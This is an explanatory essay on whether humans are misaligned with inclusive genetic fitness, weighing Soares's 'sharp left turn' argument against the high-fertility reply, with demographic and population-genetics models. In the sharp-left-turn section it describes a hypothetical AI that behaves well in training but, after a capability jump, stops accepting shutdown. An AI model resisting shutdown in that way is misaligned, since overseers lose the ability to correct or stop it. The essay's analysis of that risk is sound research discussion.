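# High-fertility groups and whether humans are misaligned with inclusive fitness

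## Inclusive fitness, falling birth rates and the comparison with AI training

People who study the risks of advanced AI often compare AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet humans now use contraception. If a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another, a company that trains an AI to serve its users may likewise end up with a system that pursues a different goal. The high-fertility reply disputes the human half of this comparison. Some groups still have large families, and proponents of the reply predict that these groups will eventually outnumber everyone else, so the mismatch between what people want and what natural selection favours will prove temporary.

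A hypothetical couple in a large city, both with careers they enjoy, use contraception for twenty years and have one child. A hypothetical Amish couple in Pennsylvania have seven. The Amish are a Christian group, mostly in the United States, who avoid much of modern technology. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an average of more than six children per Amish family as of 2013. People who make the AI argument will point to the city couple, who know how reproduction works and could afford more children but chose not to have them. Those who make the high-fertility reply will say that the city couple's line is dwindling and that the Amish couple's grandchildren will take its place.

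### Fitness and the birth rate

Inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) measures how well an organism spreads its genes, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives who share them. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how to calculate it in 1964. A parent passes half of his or her genes to each child, so a child counts for 1/2. A full sibling's child shares a quarter on average, so a niece or nephew counts for 1/4, but only if he or she would not have existed without the organism's help.

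Suppose a woman can either have a third child or spend the same years helping her brother raise a bigger family. The third child would add 1/2 to her score, and each extra nephew would add 1/4. Two extra nephews would therefore equal the child, and three would make helping the better choice. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between the two adults (1/2 for full siblings), *b* is the number of extra children the relative raises, and *c* is the number of children the helper forgoes.

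By this measure, each Amish parent scores 7/2, or 3.5, and each city parent scores 0.5. A city parent can close some of the gap by helping siblings raise more children, but matching an Amish parent would take twelve extra nieces and nephews.

The term "inclusive genetic fitness" is slightly irregular. A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong that included the AI writer Jacob Cannell, complained that biologists speak of an organism's inclusive fitness and a gene's frequency, and that the term conflates the two. Cannell answered that he had taken it from the post he was criticising and understood it as ordinary inclusive fitness. The distinction matters because a good part of the dispute is about whether to measure success for people, for genes or for the species.

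In AI training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in whatever direction improves the network's score on a criterion that the developers chose. Inner misalignment occurs when the trained system pursues a goal that differs from that criterion. This can happen even when the criterion is faultless, because a system can score well on it while acquiring a different goal. In the comparison with evolution, natural selection stands in for the training program, IGF for the score and the human mind for the trained system. The comparison does not require natural selection to have purposes of its own, only to select for one thing and produce an agent that pursues another.

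Demographers usually measure fertility with the total fertility rate (TFR). Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* defines it as the number of children a woman would have if she lived to the end of her childbearing years and, at each age, gave birth at the rate recorded for that age in one particular year. Because the TFR describes a single year rather than a generation, it drops for a while if many women put off having children until their thirties, even when they end up with as many as their mothers had.

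Replacement fertility is the TFR at which a population keeps its size without migration, about 2.1 where child mortality is low. Two children replace two parents, and Our World in Data's *Population momentum* attributes the excess over 2 to child deaths. A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility falls, because earlier high birth rates left it with many women of childbearing age. A growing world population is therefore weak evidence that people are still having enough children to replace themselves.

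The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to the Population Reference Bureau, two-thirds of people now live in countries with a rate below 2.1. Its *Beyond the Headlines* gives a rate of 4.1 for Africa, where fertility is also falling. *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, states in an abstract posted on the blog Marginal Revolution that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time ever, even counting wars and pandemics. This claim is closer to the UN figure than it looks, because the UN estimate is two years old and replacement for the world as a whole is somewhat above 2.1, since more children die in poorer countries.

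South Korea's TFR is near the bottom of the range, at 0.8 in 2025 according to its Ministry of Data and Statistics (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). At that rate each generation is well under half the size of the one before. But the TFR was up by 0.05 on the year, and it reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). The ministry attributes the recent rise in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes towards having children. Gene frequencies do not shift noticeably in two years, so rises and falls of this size have other causes, and anyone looking for natural selection in birth rates has to separate its effect from these changes.

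### Soares's sharp left turn

Cannell and his critics were arguing over a passage by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares claims that capabilities generalise better than alignment, meaning that a trained system's skills will carry over to unfamiliar tasks more reliably than its good behaviour will. His main illustration is the evolution analogy.

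Natural selection shaped apes according to their inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of IGF, because they could not reason about anything so abstract. At this stage, hunger and lust served reproduction well enough that an observer would have seen little conflict between the apes' behavior and IGF.

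Their descendants then became able to think in general terms, which let them do things far beyond anything natural selection had tested them on. Soares notes that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for better rocket engineers. The same ability made it possible for them to understand IGF itself, so they could have worked out which meals and matings would spread their genes and acted accordingly.

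Humans used their new intelligence to satisfy their old drives, whether or not this produced children. They "invent condoms," Soares writes, and fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. He predicts that developers will see good behaviour in training, but that the AI's abilities will then leap ahead and the good behaviour will turn out to have been shallow.

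Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's capabilities generalise to new situations but its alignment does not. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry gives much the same definition. Soares says the AI might start rewriting its own code at this point but need not, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Soares gives a reason, beyond the analogy with evolution, to expect skills to generalise better than goals. He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because accurate thinking is useful everywhere, so almost any route through training leads towards competence. But that competence can serve many different goals, and no comparable force pulls the system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. Soares sees the same asymmetry in people, since clever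 humans are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their love of good meals with a calculation of fitness.

Soares also describes how this might look inside an invented company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue the goals its staff describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the capability jump, the systems still reason accurately but no longer accept shutdown, because staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal. If this is right, good conduct before the jump is poor evidence of good conduct after it, as Soares says in advance. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that is no reason to expect an enhanced chimpanzee to give up its hunger drive once it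 understood IGF.

A separate question is how much one species can show about AI training. Soares calls human evolution "the one real example of intelligence being developed", but a reader of the post asked whether raising a child might be another. The same reader observed that any workable solution to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the human example alone cannot separate good proposals from bad ones. Another reader noted that natural selection acts directly on behaviour, whereas developers could build an AI that learns a model of the world and a reward, then plans using both. This reader thought the difference should help the AI's alignment generalise, but not nearly enough. Soares grants that people who can foresee the problem and adjust their training have a better chance than natural selection had. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher,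 reviews the whole exchange in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Byrnes compares Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side imagines the AI having. Byrnes's own conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

The underlying idea about organisms goes back at least to the early 1990s, when the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms execute adaptations, the drives and habits that served their ancestors, rather than pursue fitness as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison with evolution again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

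Soares uses the condom to show what people do and do not care about, in a passage that contains no birth rates. The point would also apply to the Amish couple if they have seven children because they love children and believe that God wants large families, since neither motive is a wish to spread genes. Demographic data are relevant to the dispute only when someone judges humans by how many descendants they leave.

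### The high-fertility reply

Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that humans are an alignment success because they are so numerous, whatever they want. A critic in the comments objected that people plainly spread their genes less than they could, know this, and often choose not to change. Another commenter replied that world fertility was 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 needed for a stable population. Many developed countries were below that level, but the commenter said this only meant that their populations would die out while others with higher fertility "inherit the world", for instance in Africa, in Muslim countries and among "the Amish etc." Critics replied that the people with the most freedom to choose were having the fewest children. The answer was that such groups would vanish quickly on an evolutionary timescale, because natural selection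 is "error correcting".

Written out in full, with the steps that the commenter left unstated, the argument is this:

1. Low fertility is a feature of some subpopulations, and humanity as a whole still replaces itself.
2. Other subpopulations have high fertility and will keep it.
3. Whatever leads people to have large families passes from parents to children.
4. So the low-fertility groups shrink towards nothing, and the high-fertility groups make up a growing share of humanity.
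5. So natural selection moves people's dispositions back towards reproduction. They might come to love having children more than they enjoy sex, for example, or contain more of the kind of men who forget to use condoms.
6. So the gap between human behaviour and IGF is temporary, and it is a poor model for a lasting failure in AI.

The step from the third premise to the fourth can be very fast. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has a TFR of 6.3 and the rest have a TFR of 1.05, that replacement is 2.1, and that nobody moves between the groups. The small group triples each generation while the other halves, so the small group's share rises from 1 per cent to about 6, 27 and then 69 per cent over three generations. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that nobody moves between the groups.

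If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that humanity as a whole no longer replaces itself, premise 1 no longer holds. The argument could still work, since some groups may grow while the world's population shrinks, and Amish growth does not depend on Africa's birth rate staying high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also find that birth rates have lately dropped most outside the rich world, and most among women with little money or schooling. This is a bigger problem for the commenter, who explained high fertility partly by low education, on the grounds that women with satisfying careers give up more when they have children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries since 1950 and found 219 downward country-specific trends, none of them levelling off. On that evidence, whole countries and regions seem unlikely to "keep" their fertility, so premise 2 depends mainly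 on small, separate communities such as the Amish.

### Where the sides part

People in this dispute disagree on three questions, and someone can accept the high-fertility reply on one and reject it on the others.

Soares, Cannell and Cannell's critics use different standards for what evolution selects for. Soares asks what human minds aim at, Cannell counts copies of human genes, and Cannell's critics look at whether a gene becomes more or less common relative to its rivals. What a birth rate can show depends on which standard is used. If every couple in South Korea had the same small number of children, the population would collapse, which is very bad by Cannell's measure, but no gene would gain on any other within the country. Natural selection acts on differences between families, which a national average doesn't show.

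Whether the demographic prediction is true depends on how many children of large families stay in their communities, and how many of those who stay have large families themselves. One commenter on Cannell's post suspected that selection among today's groups acts mainly on culture and much less on genes, which would leave even the most fertile communities open to outside influence.

*Would a later correction count as alignment?* Even if the prediction comes true in every detail, the city couple will still have had one child, by choice and without regret, and other people's descendants will have taken the place of theirs. This could mean that natural selection aligned human beings, or only that it replaced some of them. What the example can teach about an AI that its developers may get no chance to replace depends on which interpretation is right.

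## Whether humans are failing or succeeding by evolution's standard

According to the high-fertility reply, low birth rates are a failure that natural selection will correct. Soares thinks humans fail by evolution's standard whatever their birth rate, and Cannell thinks humans succeed spectacularly. They disagree mainly about what the standard is.

### The case for failure

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) separates two claims that Soares thinks people conflate. The weak claim is that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and regularly trade it off against other things they want. The strong claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good. Soares hopes nobody will dispute the weak claim, and he defends it with two hypothetical offers.

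Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a new faculty that does the same work for your fitness, such as drawing you to safe places with plenty of food, but by calculation and with more foresight. The offer also includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate if potential partners would find you dull. Someone who cared only about inclusive genetic fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he asks readers who would also refuse whether they are really counting future offspring when they do.

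In the other offer, someone kills you now and uses your atoms to build an entity that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. For an IGF maximiser, this would be close to the best possible outcome, but Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent. He says he would happily die and be replaced by something that pursued his own considered values just as hard, so he objects to the entity's goal rather than to dying.

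Martin Randall, a commenter on the post, doubted that such questions reveal much. People who say they would give up art for their genes may lose fitness by saying so, so even a perfect IGF maximiser would refuse. Another commenter, Alex Flint, answered that people can ask themselves the question in private. Randall replied that people are imperfect liars, so a fitness maximiser might well deceive itself too. If so, introspection cannot settle the matter, which is a good reason to look at what people do.

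Sperm donation is the favourite example. A man whose donations produce ten children adds 5 to his IGF score, more than the 3.5 an Amish parent gets from seven, and he doesn't have to raise any of them. Men who maximised IGF would pay to donate. TekhneMakre, the pseudonymous critic who later debated Cannell, pointed out under Soares's post that sperm banks pay the donors. Randall found that the banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, that customers then pass over many of those, and that the rules on abstinence make it harder to find a partner. Even so, with a 5 per cent chance of acceptance and ten children for those who get in, applying adds an expected 0.25 to a man's score, as much as an extra nephew would.

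Some people are exceptions. Shoshannah Tekofsky, another commenter, knows people who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. TekhneMakre would probably count the keenest sperm donors as exceptions, along with Donald Cline, the fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm on patients. But the weak claim is about people in general, so a few exceptions are little evidence against it.

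The strong claim also depends on Soares's argument that two goals which lead to the same actions in ordinary conditions tend to lead to different ones when someone pursues either to an extreme. For example, parents would probably still love children who had exchanged their DNA for silicon, even though the genes would be gone. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected that this argument proves too much, because a copy of Turner who also valued coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it would count as seriously misaligned with the original.

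Kaj Sotala makes a similar distinction in the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023). He accepts that a trained system may drift from what its training selected for, but denies that the human example shows the drift will be catastrophic, partly because most people still want children and deliberately try to have them.

### The case for success

Cannell accuses Soares of inspecting one detail of a design and ignoring its score. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he rates the success of a typical great ape species at 1 and that of humans above 10,000. With about eight billion people alive, that implies a typical great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members.

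On this view, a real failure would mean that intelligent species became too clever to reproduce and went extinct. Archaeologists would then find the ruins of cities built by other species, such as dinosaurs or elephants, but they have found none. Cannell acknowledges that humans could not be here to look if their own ancestors had failed, but says that this would not have hidden the ruins of other species.

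The missing ruins are weaker evidence than they first appear. A critic in the comments gave three possible explanations for their absence: misalignment is rare; it is common among intelligent species, but intelligence is rare; or intelligence usually leads beyond biology, so there is only one such transition to observe. Cannell's argument depends on the first. The critic suspected a mixture of the other two, neither of which requires misalignment to be rare.

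Cannell also sets a low standard for success. One commenter guessed that the future would reach about 1 per cent of the best possible outcome for human genes and called this a failure. Cannell answered that nobody calls a man with $100 billion a failure at being rich because he might have had $100 trillion. He would count even a few million surviving humans as a partial success. By that standard, humanity would still be a partial success if its population halved every generation for twelve generations, falling from eight billion to about two million.

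Another commenter proposed total body mass as the measure of evolutionary success, and noted that cattle then rank above humans, because humans breed them for food. A species can score well on such a measure for reasons unrelated to what its members are trying to do.

In one of the posts that Byrnes's review discusses, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts also judges humans favourably, but by a broader standard. She takes natural selection to be the tendency of the world to fill up with whatever comes into existence and lasts, which includes ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains as well as genes. Humans may not be having as many children as they could, but they have a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies, which very few things could do. Grace thinks this makes humanity surprisingly well aligned with the process that produced it, though she also sees a large risk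 that humans will destroy themselves first.

The pseudonymous essayist gwern replied that this was group selection under the name of "existence". Group selection is the idea that traits spread because they help a whole group survive. Foxes, for example, might breed less to avoid running out of rabbits. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) that if such restraint reduces an animal's offspring by more than 10 per cent, it can spread only when groups are tiny, with around five members. Biologists also looked for this restraint in predators and did not find it.

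Group selection has a better reputation now than gwern's remark might suggest. In *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2017) quotes a passage saying that many biologists regard selection among groups and selection among kin as two correct ways to calculate the same thing. Both calculate the change in gene frequencies, whereas Grace's standard is how long something lasts. Her post works better as a description of how humans have turned out than as an account of what selection favoured in their ancestors.

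### Relative frequency against total copies

TekhneMakre made the same complaint about Cannell's score. Natural selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and the total number of copies is beside the point. The Price equation, a standard formula for evolutionary change, makes this precise. When offspring inherit a trait faithfully, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

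where *z* is 1 for organisms that carry the gene and 0 for the rest, *w* is an organism's number of surviving offspring, and bars mark averages. The left side is the change in the gene's share of the population. If every organism had half as many offspring, the top and bottom of the fraction would both halve and the result would stay the same. Nothing in the formula rewards a larger population.

In the comments on Cannell's post, TekhneMakre illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. The original example has no numbers; those here are for a hypothetical species of 1,000 organisms that reproduce without mating, half of them carriers. Without either gene, each organism leaves one offspring. Carrying A adds 0.2 offspring, but every organism loses 0.4 times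 the share of the population that has A. Carrying B costs 0.2 offspring, but every organism gains 0.4 times the share that has B.

With gene A, each carrier at first leaves 1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 offspring and each non-carrier leaves 0.8, so the 500 carriers produce 500 young and the 500 non-carriers produce 400. With gene B, each carrier leaves 1.0 offspring and each non-carrier leaves 1.2.

| | Start | After one generation | After two generations |
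|---|---|---|---|
| Population with gene A | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| Share carrying A | 50% | 56% | 61% |
| Population with gene B | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Share carrying B | 50% | 45% | 41% |

Gene A spreads to every organism while the species shrinks. Each organism then leaves 0.8 offspring on average, fewer than if the gene had never appeared. Gene B disappears, although a species made up entirely of B carriers would grow by 20 per cent a generation.

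Cannell replied that genes like A can harm the groups that carry them, which creates pressure for defences at a higher level, and that organisms do have many defences against genetic parasites. Cannell also argued that the choice of formula hardly matters because humans do well on any reasonable one. Another commenter noted that a gene could reach a share of 100 per cent by cutting a population from a million to ten, which most people would call an evolutionary failure. TekhneMakre accepted that species can die out this way, but held that complex organs such as brains evolved almost entirely through competition within species. This is the stronger position on what selection favoured when it shaped the human mind, whereas Cannell's count measures how things turned out.

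### Selection-misalignment

TekhneMakre and Cannell continued their discussion in *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, where TekhneMakre first distinguished two processes. "General Evolution" is the tendency of any self-copying pattern to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the history of selection that led to one species. TekhneMakre thought Cannell was comparing humanity as a whole with General Evolution, whereas the original argument compared individual people with the selection that produced them.

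Cannell replied that individual failures are normal and that what matters is the overall result. In many species only a tiny fraction of animals reproduce at all, and selection could not work if they all did equally well. For about 10,000 years people have shaped the world according to what their brains pursue, and the world now scores very high on human fitness. Cannell concluded that any gap between what brains pursue and fitness must have had only small effects.

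This shows that the gap has not been ruinous so far, but not how much larger the score could have been, which is what interested TekhneMakre. An animal that dies young and a couple who use contraception may leave equally few descendants, but only the couple could obviously have had more by trying. TekhneMakre added that people build technology for their own reasons, and that a larger population is partly a by-product of the power it gives them. Many people also recoil at the thought of a humanity made up of copies of themselves, and some hope to move beyond DNA. Cannell dismissed predictions about the future as circular because they assume the disaster they are meant to support. TekhneMakre answered that what people say today is already evidence of what they want.

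Partway through, TekhneMakre gave up part of the case. Humans can be misaligned with evolution's utility function only if evolution has one, meaning goals about how the long-run future should go. Evolution does not plan and has no such goals. Similarly, a program that searches for faster chip layouts optimises very effectively but has no preferences about the rest of the world. Cannell still held that evolution is an optimiser and that its direction is fitness.

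TekhneMakre's replacement was selection-misalignment, in which a process selects for X and produces an agent that pursues Y. The process need not have goals. For example, an AI company's training methods could be misaligned in this way with the AI they produce, even though the goals behind the training belong to the company's staff. This definition preserves the weak claim and removes the easiest objection to it. It also separates the claim from birth rates, since the Amish couple may be pursuing Y as much as the city couple are.

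Selection may not have a single target. Sotala noted in a comment under his post that selection sometimes favours bacteria that make a toxin and sometimes favours those that don't. A commenter replied that a species that grows long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat has met the same criterion throughout. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) argues in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that the assumptions needed to treat inclusive fitness as a property of an individual organism are unlikely to hold exactly in any real population. These doubts don't show that people pursue what selection favoured, but they make it hard to say how far people's goals differ from it.

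### DNA, information or traits

A commenter on Cannell's post observed that several rules about what selection favours fit the history of life equally well. Selection might have favoured copies of literal DNA, copies in DNA and accurate simulations, or copies in any medium that does the same job. If people one day copied their minds into computers and had no further use for DNA, whether their genes had failed would depend on which rule was used, and the commenter saw no correct way to choose one.

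Cannell argued that what counts is genetic information, whatever the medium, so a civilisation that ran vast simulations of its ancestors would multiply the content of their DNA enormously. His critics worried that a loose enough definition would make almost any future a success. Some commenters on Soares's post went further and counted passing on ideas and habits as well as genes. This would explain why a man might prefer raising two children to fathering twenty he would never know, but it also makes failure much harder to detect.

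*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) uses biology to argue against the literal reading. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and the post argues that selection works on the unit of heredity. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, organisms could easily gain fitness by packing spare genomes into every cell. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. Selection spreads traits rather than extra copies of DNA. Since most people want a future with many people broadly like themselves, the post concludes that humans are "somewhat" aligned with propagating their genes.

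This answers Soares's question about silicon children well, since they might carry their parents' traits without any DNA, but it doesn't work well for the sperm bank, because a donor's children inherit his traits too. The post also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have led to fewer people, by distracting our ancestors from the work that eventually produced industry and its population boom. When a commenter asked how anyone could measure that, the author conceded it was the most speculative argument in the post. The author does accept that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind with other goals, which is all that selection-misalignment requires.

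### What low fertility counts for

If success is measured by the relative frequency of genes, falling birth rates cannot mean that humanity as a whole is failing. The shares of all the versions of a gene add up to 100 per cent, so when one version's share falls, another's must rise. Some people's genes can still fail by this standard. TekhneMakre reaches the conclusion that humans in general are failing only by comparing what people do with what they could have done.

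| Standard | Verdict on humans so far | When low fertility is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| What people aim at | Failure, with rare exceptions | Never in itself; large families can have the same motives |
| Number of humans | Great success | When numbers approach zero |
| A gene's share against its rivals | None for humanity as a whole | For those who have fewer children than others do |
| A gene's share against what its carrier could have achieved | Failure | When parents could have left more descendants |
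| Persistence in any form | Success | When it threatens survival |
| Spread of human traits | Partial success | When few people remain to carry them |

Even where low fertility does count, a small family is not necessarily a mistake. Tekofsky argued that parents may have fewer children to give each a better start, and so end up with more descendants. Rob Bensinger, who also commented on Soares's post, doubted this because richer countries tend to have lower birth rates. He added that a true IGF maximiser would at least be tempted to raise many poor children with few options, and would feel no revulsion at the idea. Arithmetic supports his doubt. If the Amish couple's seven children have seven each, the couple will have 49 grandchildren, more than the city couple's only child could have, however good its start in life.

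## Whether high-fertility groups will reverse the fall in birth rates

The Amish couple will have 49 grandchildren only if all seven of their children have seven each. The high-fertility reply doesn't require this much, because a group can still grow if some of its children leave. But it does require people from large families to have larger families than average.

### Heritable fertility and the forecast for 2100

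People from large families tend to have more children themselves. Collins and Page (2019) review the evidence in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. It goes back to 1930, when the geneticist R. A. Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 extra children for each extra child her mother had. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences, and estimates for fertility in modern populations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. In one Danish sample, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8 per cent of those born in 1968–69 but had 15.1 per cent of that group's children by the end of 1994. The group was then only about 26 years old, so part of the difference may be because people from large families start having children earlier.

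Collins and Page took the United Nations' population model and changed one assumption. In the UN model, once a country has completed the long fall from traditional to modern birth rates, its fertility drifts around a fixed average. Collins and Page replaced this with an equation that biologists use to predict how a heritable trait changes under selection:

Δ*f* = *h*² (*θ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the mean number of children per woman, *θ* is the size of family that the average child comes from, *h*² is heritability, and Δ*f* is the change in *f* over one generation.

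*θ* is larger than *f* unless all families are the same size, because large families contain a disproportionate share of the children. Suppose 1,000 women have 1,000 children in total. Of these women, 368 have none, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. Family size averages one child across the women and two across the children.

In general, the gap between *θ* and *f* equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as in the example. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the gap is 1 whatever the birth rate. With a heritability of 0.3, selection adds 0.3 children per woman each generation, or 0.05 every five years.

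That is slow for a country with very low fertility. Starting from 0.8 children per woman, South Korea would need a little over four generations, or about 130 years, to get back to 2.1. By then each new generation would be about a tenth the size of today's.

Collins and Page projected a global TFR of 2.21 at the end of this century and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the UN's assumption. They projected that the TFR would reach 2.46 in Europe and 2.67 in North America.

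Fertility has since fallen much faster than Collins and Page expected. Their projection starts from a world TFR of 2.52 in 2010–15, and the UN's 2024 estimate was 2.25, so most of the decline they expected by 2100 happened in about a decade. Part of the error comes from UN forecasts that they kept for countries where fertility was still falling, so a country that completed its transition long ago is a better test. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) reports that the US rate fell from slightly over 2 in 2007 to around 1.66, whereas the equation implies a rise of about 0.01 a year. Selection may still have been raising fertility at that rate, but if so, other causes were lowering it about three times as fast.

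Collins and Page warn that new ways of living, such as very attractive virtual reality, could delay the recovery. They also suggest that such shocks may weaken, because people in rich countries already have almost complete control over their fertility. Anything that lowers it further would have to differ from the pressures that today's large families have already withstood.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist modelled this possibility in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014). In their model, people inherit a preference about family size from their parents but copy their way of life from others. A low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly once it appears. People who still prefer large families then become more common each generation, and fertility recovers. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, fertility can stay low.

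France gives some reason to doubt that birth rates will recover quickly. Its birth rate began to fall in the late 1700s, earlier than in other countries, so selection for higher fertility has had the longest time to work there. If selection had added 0.3 children per woman each generation, seven generations would have added about two. French fertility is above the European average but still below replacement.

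### How a group with large families can shrink

Even a group that keeps its fertility above replacement can decline, as Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show with a simple model. It counts only women, who belong to either a high-fertility or a low-fertility type. If nobody joins the high-fertility type from outside, its numbers fall whenever

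*p* × *F* < 1

where *F* is the number of daughters per woman and *p* is retention, the share of children born into the group who stay in it as adults. With 1.2 daughters per woman, for example, the group has to keep at least 83 per cent of them.

A high-fertility group may shrink even with recruits from outside. In the paper's main example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. Of the daughters of high-fertility women, 80 per cent are high-fertility themselves, and 75 per cent of the daughters of low-fertility women are low-fertility. If there are 1,000 high-fertility women and 325 low-fertility women, the first group has 1,200 daughters, of whom 960 are high-fertility and 240 are low-fertility. The second group has about 107 daughters, of whom 27 are high-fertility and 80 are low-fertility. The next generation therefore has 987 high-fertility women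 and 320 low-fertility women.

The total has fallen by about 1.3 per cent and will fall by the same proportion every generation, so the population would take more than fifty generations to halve. About three-quarters of the population is of the high-fertility type throughout. A researcher who surveyed these women would find that mothers with more daughters tend to have daughters with larger families, and might wrongly conclude that the population was bound to grow. If retention were 85 per cent instead of 80, the population would grow.

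Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that high fertility itself will last. They compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its births. In all but two, the number of children women had by age 30 was falling. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence, and found a clear decline in every group. Some of these women may only have postponed having children, but the older ones, whose fertility Arenberg and colleagues could follow to later ages, show the same trend.

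This extends the earlier evidence about whole countries to broad social classes. It is much weaker evidence about the Amish, because a category such as "rural Muslim women in south India with some schooling" has no equivalent of the Amish church, which can expel members, or of the Amish rule against televisions.

### Kaufmann's forecast

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), Eric Kaufmann looked at more tightly knit groups and forecast that religious people would make up a growing share of the population, because the most religious families have the most children and keep enough of them in the faith. He named the groups, so readers can now check his forecast.

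Most projections of growth in high-fertility groups have done badly. Kaufmann quoted a projection by the sociologist Rodney Stark that there would be 63 million Mormons by 2080 if their numbers grew by 30 per cent a decade. By the church's count, membership rose by 18 per cent between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 million to 16.7 million. The number of new children in the church fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. The fertility rate in Utah, which is about two-thirds Mormon, has dropped below replacement.

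Hispanic Catholics were also expected to make the United States more religious, but Hispanic fertility has since fallen below replacement, and fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers call themselves Catholic. Hispanic Americans had a TFR between 2.6 and 3 in the 1990s and 2000s, but these women ended up with between 2.2 and 2.6 children on average. Immigrant women often have a child soon after they arrive, which inflates the TFR.

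Fertility has also fallen in many Muslim populations. It is at or below replacement in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Bangladesh, though still well above replacement in Pakistan. Saudi fertility kept falling after the government banned oral contraceptives in 1975.

The main exceptions are the Amish, along with two smaller groups related to them, and the Haredim, strictly Orthodox Jews who live mostly in Israel. The high-fertility reply holds if even one group succeeds, so the failure of others does not refute it. But anyone who relies on the Amish today is choosing from the groups whose fertility has stayed high, and many of the groups whose fertility fell also looked durable in 2010.

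### The Amish and the Haredim

The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies estimates in its *Amish Population Profile 2026* that North America had 421,200 Amish people in June 2026 and that at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church. Stone and colleagues measured Amish fertility from a large government survey and from directories that the Amish compile, and both sources gave a TFR of just over six. One of the researchers, the demographer Cory Anderson, puts the figure at 6.1 in an interview with Penn State.

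The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach 2025) gives a Haredi population of 1.45 million and a TFR of 6.5 for 2021–23. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky 2026), which uses an algorithm to identify Haredim in government records, gives lower figures of 1.31 million and 6.2. It estimates that 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave the community.

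Dividing a group's TFR by the replacement level of 2.1 gives roughly how many of each woman's daughters survive to childbearing age. Multiplying that number by retention gives the factor by which the group grows in a generation.

| | Amish | Haredim in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 | 1.45 million |
| TFR | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Retention | 85% | 86.5% |
| Size of next generation relative to this one | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
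| TFR at which growth would stop, at current retention | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Retention at which growth would stop, at current TFR | 34% | 32% |

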